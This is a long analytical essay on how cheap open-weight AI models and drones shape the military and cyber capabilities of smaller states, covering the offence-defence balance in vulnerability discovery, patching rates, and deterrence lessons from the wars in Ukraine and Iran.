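A state that has downloaded a model still needs computers to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates for open models. Mozilla estimated that China's open-weight models lag the frontier by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. But Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and its recommended set-up has at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

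In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer hardware were matching the frontier within a year. For a poor state that has no large data centre and wants to run everything on its own equipment, a year is therefore probably a better estimate of the lag than three months.

AI chips are also unevenly distributed. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. This uneven distribution limits how many copies of a model a state can run at once more than it limits access to the model. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4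 Pro. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost less than the average price of one of the German-built drones. These figures exclude the cost of operators and of getting into a real target.

Drones depend much less on this. A drone searching for a ship while the enemy jams its radio must run its software on board, and it cannot carry 64 accelerators, so it uses small image-recognition programs descended from the kind that cost $5 to train in 2021. Recognising a half-hidden vehicle through smoke is much harder than sorting photographs, and Russia's automatic target recognition still makes many errors. But a state that wants better guidance needs battlefield images, suitable cameras and time for testing more than the latest language model.

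### From a model to a military capability

*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, groups autonomous weapons by how hard they are to make or buy. Its "minimum viable product" class combines homemade and commercial parts, and is the most likely to spread because the software, hardware and skills it requires are widely available. These weapons are often fragile, and a single one makes little difference to a modern army, but large numbers can trouble Western forces that lack numbers of their own.

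"Military off the shelf" weapons are finished products with a high degree of autonomy. Anyone with enough money can buy them, and RUSI considers their spread almost as likely and their effect greater. They include air defences as well as attack weapons, so their spread can strengthen both offence and defence. Morocco's IRIFI probably belongs in this class.

"Boutique" weapons are expensive systems that a few countries are developing for a specific purpose, such as defeating one part of an opponent's strategic defences or deterrent. RUSI considers them the most destabilising and expects few states beyond the wealthiest to obtain them soon.

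In this scheme, capabilities that are easier to acquire are therefore less dangerous. That is somewhat reassuring for nuclear deterrence, although an ordinary attack drone can still damage an exposed radar or a parked bomber. RUSI adds that armed forces will adopt an autonomous weapon only if it has an advantage over what they already use, and in many areas advanced conventional weapons still do better.

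Even the United States finds it hard to adopt military AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks in technology, industry and the armed forces' own institutions. Steckler drew on experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities.

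The drones still need a pilot's close involvement, although their autonomy is improving. The United States would need much more manufacturing capacity to make them in very large numbers. It would also need alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist. It would have to redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply chains to use the drones fully. Steckler also blames decades of military dominance for a culture and a bureaucracy that resist change. Testing slows adoption too, but Steckler would modernise it rather than cut it, because soldiers will not use systems they do not trust.

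Steckler expects a total war to lower most of these barriers, since governments fighting for survival spend more and argue less. Some technical and industrial problems would remain, and there might not be time to solve them during the war. Software that isn't part of a drone is easier to build and distribute, but it also has to work with existing systems, and its users have to trust it.

Smaller states face a different mix of obstacles. A country that fears invasion has more reason to change its habits than a superpower at peace, and Ukraine has changed quickly. A state on good terms with China can keep buying the Chinese components that the United States wants to replace, but Taiwan cannot safely depend on them. A small state can also avoid much of the manufacturing problem by buying finished drones, as Morocco plans to do. But it will have fewer engineers to adapt them and fewer officers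 to spare for retraining.

These differences can matter more than the lag between models. Commey distinguishes between when someone obtains a model and when they can use it effectively. Suppose a leading power needs four years to bring a new model into military service, and a rival that obtains an equivalent three months later needs two. The rival has a working system after 27 months and the leader after 48. If the rival needs six years, it has one after 75 months. A government can therefore infer very little from a three-month lag in access about which side will be ready first.

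### What a state of modest means can get now

A capability counts as easily acquired only if the state can also use it. This excludes several that seem easy to acquire if one considers only the model or the airframe.

| Capability | Main obstacle | Easily acquired now? |
|---|---|---|
| Software for sorting intelligence, translating and planning | Secure computers and staff who check the results | Yes, at a level some months to a year behind the frontier |
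| Guidance for the last stretch of a drone's flight | Errors in difficult conditions | Yes, usually inside a finished drone |
| Cyber attacks on poorly maintained systems | Skilled operators and access to the target | Yes |
| Cyber attacks on well-guarded systems | Months behind the best closed models, with active defenders to overcome | Not reliably |
| Thousands of drones with crews and steady supplies | Factories, components, training and doctrine | Only over several years, or with a partner's help |
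| Large swarms that cooperate without human control | Immature technology, even in leading armed forces | No |
| Autonomous weapons designed to defeat a rival's strategic defences | Cost, and detailed knowledge of the target | No |

Cyber operations are the most likely to change category soon, because a new open-weight model can improve every user's tools at once. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 has already built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, though this does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more from such models. The drone force will change more slowly, because it needs trained crews as well as software.

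This difference in speed also affects how tempting a preventive attack is. A government that fears its rival's next AI model has only months to act and no worthwhile target to bomb, because the rival can keep copies anywhere. Drone factories and training grounds are more likely targets because they take years to build and are much easier to find.

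## Whether abundant AI favours cyber attack or cyber defence

An AI model that finds software flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. When such models become cheap, both sides find more flaws, and it is not obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied more generally what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. In their models of invasions and of software flaws, such investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

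### Why the advantage changes sides

Strategists often express the offence-defence balance as a single ratio. If the ratio is 3 to 1, an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. They start instead from a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives an attacker's expected success when it invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. The ratio needed for success can then change as the investments grow.

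In their model of an invasion, a border has ten points where an attacker might break through. The defender does not know which ones the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops, but it can use only a limited number at each point, counted here as one unit, and it needs more than a two-to-one advantage there to break through. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it against a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through. With five, none get through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker's advantage is at most two-to-one.

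The attacker's early advantage comes from gaps in the defence. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German plan exploited this gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed it, and Germany's larger army would then have been less useful.

The software model works similarly. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Each side finds flaws at random from a fixed stock of *N*, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to have *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* zero days. With ten flaws in total, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days if each side finds one flaw, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten. Better tools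 have the same effect as more effort, so the model applies directly to AI.

This complicates Jervis's question of whether a dollar of defence offsets a dollar of attack. In this example, if the defender puts in *D* units of effort, the attacker must find 10/(10 − *D*) flaws to expect one zero day. When the defender goes from four units to five, the attacker needs only a third of a unit more to keep up, but when the defender goes from eight to nine, the attacker needs five more. The advantage can therefore shift from attackers to defenders over time as the defender's effort grows.

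Some contests never reach a phase that favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a warship. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile and every missile that isn't stopped hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20. The defender could avoid this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that nothing got through, which they doubt is possible. They think this is more plausible with interceptor drones, which could hover, coordinate and tackle several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain.

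### An illustration with ten flaws

Suppose a country's network contains ten undiscovered flaws. An attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *x*, and the defender patches every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw that it has found and the defender has not, so each flaw is usable with probability *x*(1 − *x*). The attacker therefore has at least one usable flaw with probability 1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))¹⁰. As AI tools improve, *x* rises for both sides.

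In practice, defenders do not patch every flaw they find. If they patch only a share *q*, the probability that the attacker finds a given flaw and can still use it becomes *x*(1 − *qx*). The table gives the attacker's chance of holding at least one usable flaw.

| Share of flaws each side finds (*x*) | All found flaws patched (*q* = 1) | Nine-tenths patched (*q* = 0.9) | Half patched (*q* = 0.5) |
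|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 0.99 | 9.5% | 68% | Over 99% |

The attacker's chance peaks when *x* equals 1/(2*q*). With complete patching (*q* = 1), the peak is at *x* = 1/2, and improving the tools beyond that point helps the defender. If *q* is one half or less, the attacker's chance keeps rising until *x* reaches its maximum of 1, so every improvement in the tools helps the attacker.

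The number of flaws in a system also matters. If a system had 1,000 flaws, both sides found 99 per cent of them and the defender patched all it found, the attacker would still expect to know of about ten unpatched flaws. Both sides would have to find 99.99 per cent to bring the attacker's chance of knowing of at least one down to 9.5 per cent. Garfinkel and Dafoe count the average number of zero days, but an attacker that needs only one way in cares about the chance of having at least one. Large and complicated systems therefore probably favour attackers for longer than the average suggests.

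A head start helps the defender. If the defender has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of the ten flaws and patches all it finds, an attacker with a 50 per cent chance of finding each flaw has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that is unpatched. If both had a 50 per cent chance of finding each flaw, the attacker's chance would be 94 per cent. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing to try to give defenders such a head start. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the project gave companies including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure critical software before attackers had similar tools. Open-weight models trail the leading models by about half a year in cyber operations, so defenders have roughly that long to find the flaws and install the patches.

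Defenders would also benefit if they and attackers tended to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than human researchers do. If both sides ran identical tools and the defender patched everything promptly, the attacker would have no flaws left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite RAND research suggesting that attackers and defenders have seldom found the same flaws, but they do not consider it conclusive, and it predates today's AI tools.

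### What defenders and attackers found in 2026

Most publicly reported security flaws receive a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 47,801 new entries in 2025 and 109,348 between 1 January and 5 December 2026. The monthly total rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. Serious flaws increased almost as fast, with entries rated high or critical making up 48 per cent of January's total and 46 per cent of November's. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026).

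Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, and attackers were known to be using only one of them, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The company credits language models for the volume. It had fixed 180 in October 2025, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025's annual total* (2026).

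If defenders had found nearly every flaw, they would be finding fewer new ones. The number of published flaws is rising, which suggests that software as a whole has not reached the phase that favours defence. This is weak evidence, because better tools find flaws that earlier ones could not, and companies may publish a flaw months after discovering it.

AI may come much closer to finding every flaw in individual components. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a scanner that rediscovered 96 per cent of the flaws confirmed over five years in one part of Windows and all of those in another. If each side had a 96 per cent chance of finding each of the ten flaws in the illustration, and the defender patched all it found, the attacker would have a 32 per cent chance of finding at least one that the defender had missed. But the flaws in Microsoft's test may have been easier to find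 than those that remain, because people had already found them.

Attackers do not seem to have kept pace with the discoveries. VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that they exploit at a steady 1.4 per cent or so. At that rate the number exploited would still rise, from about 670 of the 2025 entries to about 1,530 of the 2026 entries so far. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026), attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as before. In September, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which tracks such flaws, wrote on its blog that active exploits had not "yet" spiked to match the discoveries, as CyberScoop reported.

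Attackers seem to gain more from slow patching than from finding flaws first. Of the flaws that VulnCheck recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026, only 23 per cent showed signs of an attack on or before the day of publication, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Attackers are also getting faster at using public flaws, as the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

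All these figures leave out attacks nobody has noticed. Criminals who attack thousands of targets soon attract attention, whereas a government may keep a zero day for years and use it once. The data are therefore better evidence about ordinary cybercrime than about the tools states would use in a war.

### Patching is slower than discovery

Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic and its partners had reported 5,087 of these to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, or 12 per cent of those reported.

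VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, the public list of individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 findings. The reason for the difference between 629 and 217 is unclear, but either count puts *q* far below one half.

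Many reports are recent, which explains some of the shortfall. In early September the ledger contained about 2,500 entries that Anthropic had not withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those entries, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of them.

Other reports may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Maintainers are also likely to fix the most dangerous flaws first, so *q* for the flaws an attacker would want is probably higher than the overall share.

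Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match between two of Anthropic's own findings. The 1,654 duplicates in the ledger therefore don't measure how often different searchers find the same flaw, although VulnCheck treats them as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending.

The ledger also covers only a small part of what AI has found. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). A large company can assign engineers to this work, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, so *q* is likely to be higher for commercial software.

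A patch protects nobody until users install it. If a company patches 90 per cent of the flaws it finds and a country has installed half of those patches, *q* for that country is only 45 per cent, which is below the threshold in the illustration. Large organisations often test updates before installing them to check that they do not break other software, and 1,400 fixes in a month make this harder. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that AI lets people study patches faster.

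An attack on medical software in November 2026 shows how little time users may have to install updates. OpenEMR is a free patient-records system used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of its flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. VulnCheck's decoy copies of the system in seven countries recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, from just 12 internet addresses. A hospital that took a month to test its updates would have been exposed throughout.

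The evidence suggests that abundant AI will favour defenders where software makers fix flaws quickly and updates install automatically, as on modern phones and web browsers. It will probably favour attackers for some years where updates are slow or no longer available. A country's exposure to cyber attack therefore depends at least as much on how it maintains its computers as on which AI models it can get.

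### Why an attacker's advantage may deter little

Garfinkel and Dafoe draw no conclusion about whether war becomes more likely, because scholars disagree about the effect of an attacker's advantage. They cite the political scientist Erik Gartzke for the idea that such an advantage in cyberspace can support defence in the physical world. For example, if cheap AI gave a weak state a reliable way into a stronger neighbour's networks, the weak state might hope to deter an invasion by threatening to retaliate against those networks.

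The main difficulty with using cyberattacks as a deterrent is that they rarely do lasting harm. Victims can usually restore their data, replace equipment and close the flaw. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran still had a nuclear programme in 2025, when the United States bombed it. Suppose an invader expects a net gain of 50 from an invasion, after allowing for the risk of defeat. If the victim has a 94 per cent chance of retaliating successfully but can inflict harm of only 10, the threat reduces the expected gain by 9.4, and the invader still benefits from attacking. The harm would have to exceed about 53 to deter the invasion. If better defences cut the chance of successful retaliation to 61 per cent, the harm would have to exceed about 82. A threat to inflict only 10 would fail to deter this invasion whichever side AI favours.

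Cyber tools are also hard to display. Taiwan can let Chinese observers count its drones without making most of them useless, but a state that reveals the flaw it plans to exploit lets its rival patch it. If the state reveals nothing, its rival may not believe that it has any cyber tools. This makes it hard to meet Schelling's requirement of a clear threat.

Abundance eases this problem somewhat. A state with 200 zero-days can spare one for a demonstration much more easily than a state with two. It can also build a reputation by using its tools against another country and acknowledging it, as the United States has done with its cyber operations against Iran and Venezuela. A state with modest resources usually has no such record, and it may be reluctant to create one by attacking a third country.

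Stockpiled flaws also lose value as defenders discover them. If the defender has a 10 per cent chance each month of finding and patching a given flaw, the flaw has a 53 per cent chance of surviving six months. Stuxnet exploited four zero-day flaws in Windows. An operation that needed all four would have an 8 per cent chance of still being possible after six months. The release of a better AI model could also expose many stockpiled flaws at once. A government that expects to lose its tools soon has a reason to use them early in a crisis, so an attacker's advantage may weaken crisis stability without doing much to prevent war.

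Cyber operations may contribute more to denial than to punishment. Disrupting an invader's fuel deliveries or communications for two days could matter a great deal if its troops were landing on those days. But the defender would need access to the right systems at the right moment, and could not easily prove beforehand that it had this access. An invader that did not know about the threat would not be deterred by it, even if the operation later defeated the invasion.

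### The danger to infrastructure

An attack on infrastructure could do much more harm. A power cut lasting weeks in winter could kill many people, and a long failure of the payment system could stop a country from buying food. If such an attack had a 50 per cent chance of success and would do harm worth 200, it would subtract 100 from the value of the invasion in the example, easily enough to deter it.

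Infrastructure is also where slow patching is most likely to favour attackers. Operators cannot always shut down a power station or a hospital to install an update, and some of their equipment is too old to receive updates. In Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti estimates that only about four in ten of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 were in products that continuous patching can fix quickly. Anthropic takes the danger seriously enough to reserve its least restricted access for organisations with permission to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks.

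Hidden access to infrastructure might solve part of the display problem. A government that discovers one intrusion in its power grid cannot be sure it has found them all, so it may still worry about others after the intruder loses that route.

The threat has to be believable as well as severe. A weak state that blacked out a stronger neighbour's cities would invite heavy bombing in return, so it is unlikely to do this over a border incident. During an invasion it would have much less to lose, and Waltz's argument about threats to a homeland would apply. This makes infrastructure attacks a possible last resort against conquest, if they can do lasting damage. Doing lasting damage is harder than breaking into a network, because the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the equipment and a way to stop the operators from switching to manual control.

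Preparing such an attack could also provoke the war it was meant to prevent. A state could use the same hidden access to retaliate or to strike first, so a neighbour that discovered it could not tell which the state intended. Doubt about who had planted it would make this worse. Such a rivalry would resemble the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds.

Defence carries less of this risk, and small states can get much of their defence from others. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in patching a program as one collective defender, so if Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, Baltic governments don't have to find it themselves. They still need people to install the patch, and they get no such help with custom-built control systems or software that its maker has abandoned.

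## What recent wars show about cheap drones and deterrence

It is hard to judge deterrence from wars, because when deterrence succeeds there is no war to study. Suppose 20 states buy drones to deter a stronger neighbour, and this works for 15 of them while the other five are attacked. A researcher who studies only the five wars will count five failures and no successes. It is equally easy to credit drones with a peace that might have held without them. China had not invaded Taiwan before Taiwan began buying large numbers of drones, so the absence of an invasion since then doesn't show that the drones deterred one.

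Even strong deterrents often fail. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a 1988 study by the political scientist Paul Huth of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally. In 24 of them (41.4 per cent), the adversary escalated anyway. A few wars that drones did not prevent are therefore weak evidence of how often drones would prevent one.

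Deterrence depends on what an attacker expects before the war, so success in battle does not prove that a drone force deterred anyone. A force that turns out stronger than the attacker expected has failed to deter that attack, however many tanks it destroys, though it may still deter the next one. For each war, it helps to ask separately whether cheap weapons prevented an attack, limited it or made it easier to start.

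### Ukraine

Ukraine had no large drone industry when Russia invaded in February 2022, so the invasion does not test whether its present industry would have deterred Moscow. Cheap drones have since limited what Russia can do on land. Surveillance drones spot vehicles as they gather, and operators steer small explosive drones into them one after another. Kempkey and colleagues write that cheap drones and dense surveillance have made massed armoured assaults "ruinously expensive". *The Cost Curve as Deterrent* (2026), a paper on the economics of modern war, prices a small explosive drone at $500. If a tank cost $3 million and took 20 such drones to destroy, the defender would spend $10,000, or one three-hundredth of the tank's price.

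Ukraine's results at sea may be harder to repeat elsewhere, for example against China, whose navy is much newer than Russia's. According to a RUSI commentary, cheap weapons can deny victory to a far stronger opponent, but Ukraine's explosive boats succeeded largely against ageing Soviet-era ships that were not designed for such a threat.

Long-range drones test deterrence by punishment, because each side can hit the other's cities, factories and power stations. In May 2026 Russia launched 7,717 long-range drones and missiles, according to the monthly *Ukraine Air War Monitor* from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The foundation sees no sign that this volume is bringing Russia closer to its aims, such as the collapse of Ukraine's energy supply. Ukraine has struck back at drone factories and their suppliers. In its review of 2025, quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s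 “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*, the foundation credits those strikes with restricting Russian production and reports that the number of drones Russia launched fell steadily from August 2025.

Fear of retaliation has not stopped Russia or Ukraine from attacking the other. In June 2025, Ukraine even attacked Russian bombers, although Russia has nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the threat of drone retaliation does little to restrain governments already fighting for high stakes. It is weaker evidence about peacetime, when leaders have less invested in the outcome and could still avoid the damage altogether.

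The advantage has shifted repeatedly between long-range drones and air defences. Russia has launched thousands of jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones since late summer 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). They fly much faster than the older propeller-driven models. By the week of 22 to 28 November, they made up nearly 60 per cent of the more than 1,900 drones Russia sent, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The rates below come from Ukrainian officials or from analysts who use Ukrainian data.

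| Period | Type of drone | Share stopped | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | All long-range | 98% | Unmanned Airspace |
| October 2025 | All long-range | As low as 80% | Unmanned Airspace |
| September 2026 | Jet-powered | About 55% | Kyiv Independent |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Jet-powered | 77% | UA.News |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Others, including decoys | 91% | UA.News |
| Early December 2026 | Jet-powered | At least 80% | Kyiv Independent |
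| Early December 2026 | Ordinary Shahed type | 95–100% | Kyiv Independent |

In that November week, 255 jet-powered drones and about 70 others got through, so jets made up nearly four-fifths of the drones that Ukraine failed to stop. One new model had made a defence that worked almost perfectly against the old one much less effective. Ukraine regained a good part of that lost effectiveness within three months.

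A country with a high interception rate can still be unsafe. Fewer drones evaded Ukraine's defences in June 2026 than in May (571 against 634), but they struck more targets (485 against 458), according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The Kyiv Independent reports that 2026 has been the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since the first year of the invasion.

The rates also vary widely from night to night. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that 40 to 50 per cent of drones hit something on days when Russia sent 100 to 200 of them. In some much larger raids deep into Ukraine, the share fell to 5 per cent. Longer flights give defenders more chances to shoot, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the figures are evidence against the common assumption that a bigger salvo always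 overwhelms the defence.

AI has played a real but limited part in the drone war between Russia and Ukraine. Russia's Lancet, a small loitering munition, carries a commercial Nvidia computer that recognises targets in the last stage of flight. Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone video and was flagging roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week in September 2024. Kempkey and colleagues, who describe both systems, add that neither side has fielded fully autonomous swarms. The war therefore provides strong evidence about the use of cheap drones in large numbers, but much weaker evidence about drones that choose their own targets.

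### What it costs to stop a drone

The Shahed-136, the Iranian drone from which Russia developed its propeller-driven Geran-2, costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000 (Michigan Public, 2026). An American Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, according to *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If each drone costs $35,000, the midpoint of the Shahed estimate, and every missile hits its drone, the cost-exchange ratio is about 114, meaning the defender spends about $114 for each dollar the attacker spends.

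The same report puts the price of Ukraine's interceptor drones at $2,000 to $4,000 and cites Ukrainian officials who say that more than 60 per cent succeed. At $3,000 each and a 60 per cent success rate, the defender needs an average of 1/0.6 interceptors to stop each drone, at a cost of $5,000. The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's falls to 5,000/35,000, or 0.14, so the attacker now spends seven times as much as the defender.

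Against 1,000 Shaheds costing $35 million, the defender would therefore spend $4 billion on Patriots or $5 million on interceptor drones. In Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses*, Wild Hornets claims that its Sting interceptor costs as little as $1,400 and is 90 per cent effective, which would lower the ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's to about 0.04. CSIS reports that Ukraine built more than 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025 and that deliveries were approaching 950 a day that December.

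Ukraine first fired Patriot missiles at Shahed drones, then turned to cheaper weapons such as the Gepard anti-aircraft gun because it could not sustain the expense, Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center told Middle East Eye.

Jet-powered drones have again raised the ratio of interception cost to drone cost. Ukraine's F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of them, but the air force is short of the missiles the fighters use. If a jet drone costs $100,000 and a fighter needs one $1 million missile to destroy it, the ratio is 10, before counting the cost of the flight. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports that Ukraine is testing new interceptor drones, some of which have already downed dozens of jet drones. If such an interceptor cost $10,000 and hit half the time, the ratio would be 0.2.

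A ratio calculated from the most expensive missile can therefore mislead. Another CSIS study, *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, reports that the United States and the Gulf states generally used helicopters, aircraft and short-range ground systems against Iranian drones in 2026, rather than Patriots. In Military Times' *Iran can still fire drones and missiles* (2026), Francesco Schiavi of the Middle East Institute Switzerland cites estimates that defenders spent $20 to $28 on defensive fire for each dollar Iran spent on drones. That is still expensive, but about a fifth of the Patriot figure.

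The ratio also leaves out what the defender is protecting. Firing a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone makes sense if the drone would otherwise do $50 million of damage to a refinery. In a long war, air defence depends on whether the defender can keep paying and, above all, replace its missiles as fast as it uses them.

### Iran

Iran had one of the world's largest stocks of drones and missiles, but this did not deter Israel and the United States from attacking it twice within nine months. Israel started the first war in June 2025, and the United States joined later. Both attacked again on 28 February 2026.

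Before the June 2025 war, Israel had already seen how little Iran's drones could do against it. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones, and only about nine ballistic missiles hit, according to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). In its next large attack, Iran used more ballistic missiles and no drones or cruise missiles. Israel's defence ministry reported that it intercepted 99 per cent of hundreds of Iranian drones in the June 2025 war, according to the American think tank FDD (2025). Iran's missiles were a more serious threat, and Israel and the United States fired around 200 interceptors at them, costing more than $1 billion. The April 2024 attack probably weakened Iran's deterrence, although a public demonstration can strengthen it.

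Iran's arsenal may also have been a reason to attack it. According to *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026), Washington wanted in 2026 to dismantle Iran's military capabilities and cut its support for regional allies, while Israel wanted to end Iran's nuclear programme and destroy the Lebanese group Hezbollah. This lends some support to the view that the spread of weapons leads to preventive attacks. But nobody can separate the effect of Iran's missiles from that of its nuclear programme, and there is little sign that either attacker went to war over cheap drones alone.

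The drones achieved far more once the war began, mainly against the Gulf states. CSIS counted 867 drones and 339 missiles launched by Iran on 1 March, then 190 to 392 strikes a day for the rest of the week. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones in eight days. It said it had intercepted 876 of the first 941, or 93 per cent. Iran also hit Qatar, which was trying to mediate. In the crowded skies over Kuwait, air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. A drone strike there also killed six American soldiers, the deadliest attack on US troops in the war, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

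By November 2026 Iran had launched more than 4,900 Shahed drones and at least 2,200 ballistic missiles, according to Bloomberg figures in Hindustan Times' *Iran can produce 50 ballistic missiles a month*. At $35,000 each, the Shaheds would have cost about $170 million, roughly as much as 43 Patriot missiles.

Missiles drained the defenders' interceptor stocks more than drones did. Fox News reported that JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes American security ties with Israel, estimated that Bahrain may have used up to 87 per cent of its Patriot interceptors, the Emirates and Kuwait about 75 per cent, and Qatar about 40 per cent. Israel's defences stopped almost 90 per cent of the 650 medium-range missiles Iran fired at it. But Breaking Defense (2026) judges that defending Israel used up a larger share of the available American interceptors than of Iran's missiles.

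Shuker and Milburn argue that Iran turned this pressure into political leverage. It threatened the Gulf economies, closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the region's oil passes, and waited for its enemies to tire. Two officials familiar with the planning told NBC News that the Trump administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said "it took a while for them to understand" how big the risk was. If so, deterrence failed partly because Washington did not take the threat seriously enough.

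Their conclusion, from July 2026, that Iran was dictating the terms of peace now looks too strong. The American military later restored Gulf oil shipments to pre-war highs, according to The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?*, although attacks on ships then reached a record in October. The United States still had a naval blockade in December. Much of Iran's leverage in the strait also came from mines and geography. A country with the same drones but no coast beside a vital shipping route would have had much less.

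Iran's arsenal may have helped to limit the war. In November President Trump ruled out further military action, and The New Arab reports that he and senior officials admitted that the war had contributed to the Republicans' heavy defeat in the midterm elections. Advocates of cheap deterrents could call this a delayed success, since Iran made the war more damaging for the United States until it lost interest in continuing. But Trump explained his decision by saying that Iran was militarily finished. The blockade also let Washington keep up the pressure without major strikes, so the evidence for the advocates' reading is only moderate.

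The attack does not seem to have set Iran's missile forces back for long either. Bloomberg reported a Western intelligence assessment that Iran still has at least 1,700 ballistic missiles and can build about 50 a month, half its pre-war rate. At that rate, if it fired none for a year, it would have at least 2,300, more than it is known to have launched in the war. A preventive strike makes most sense when the rival would need years to rebuild, but Iran apparently needs far less time.

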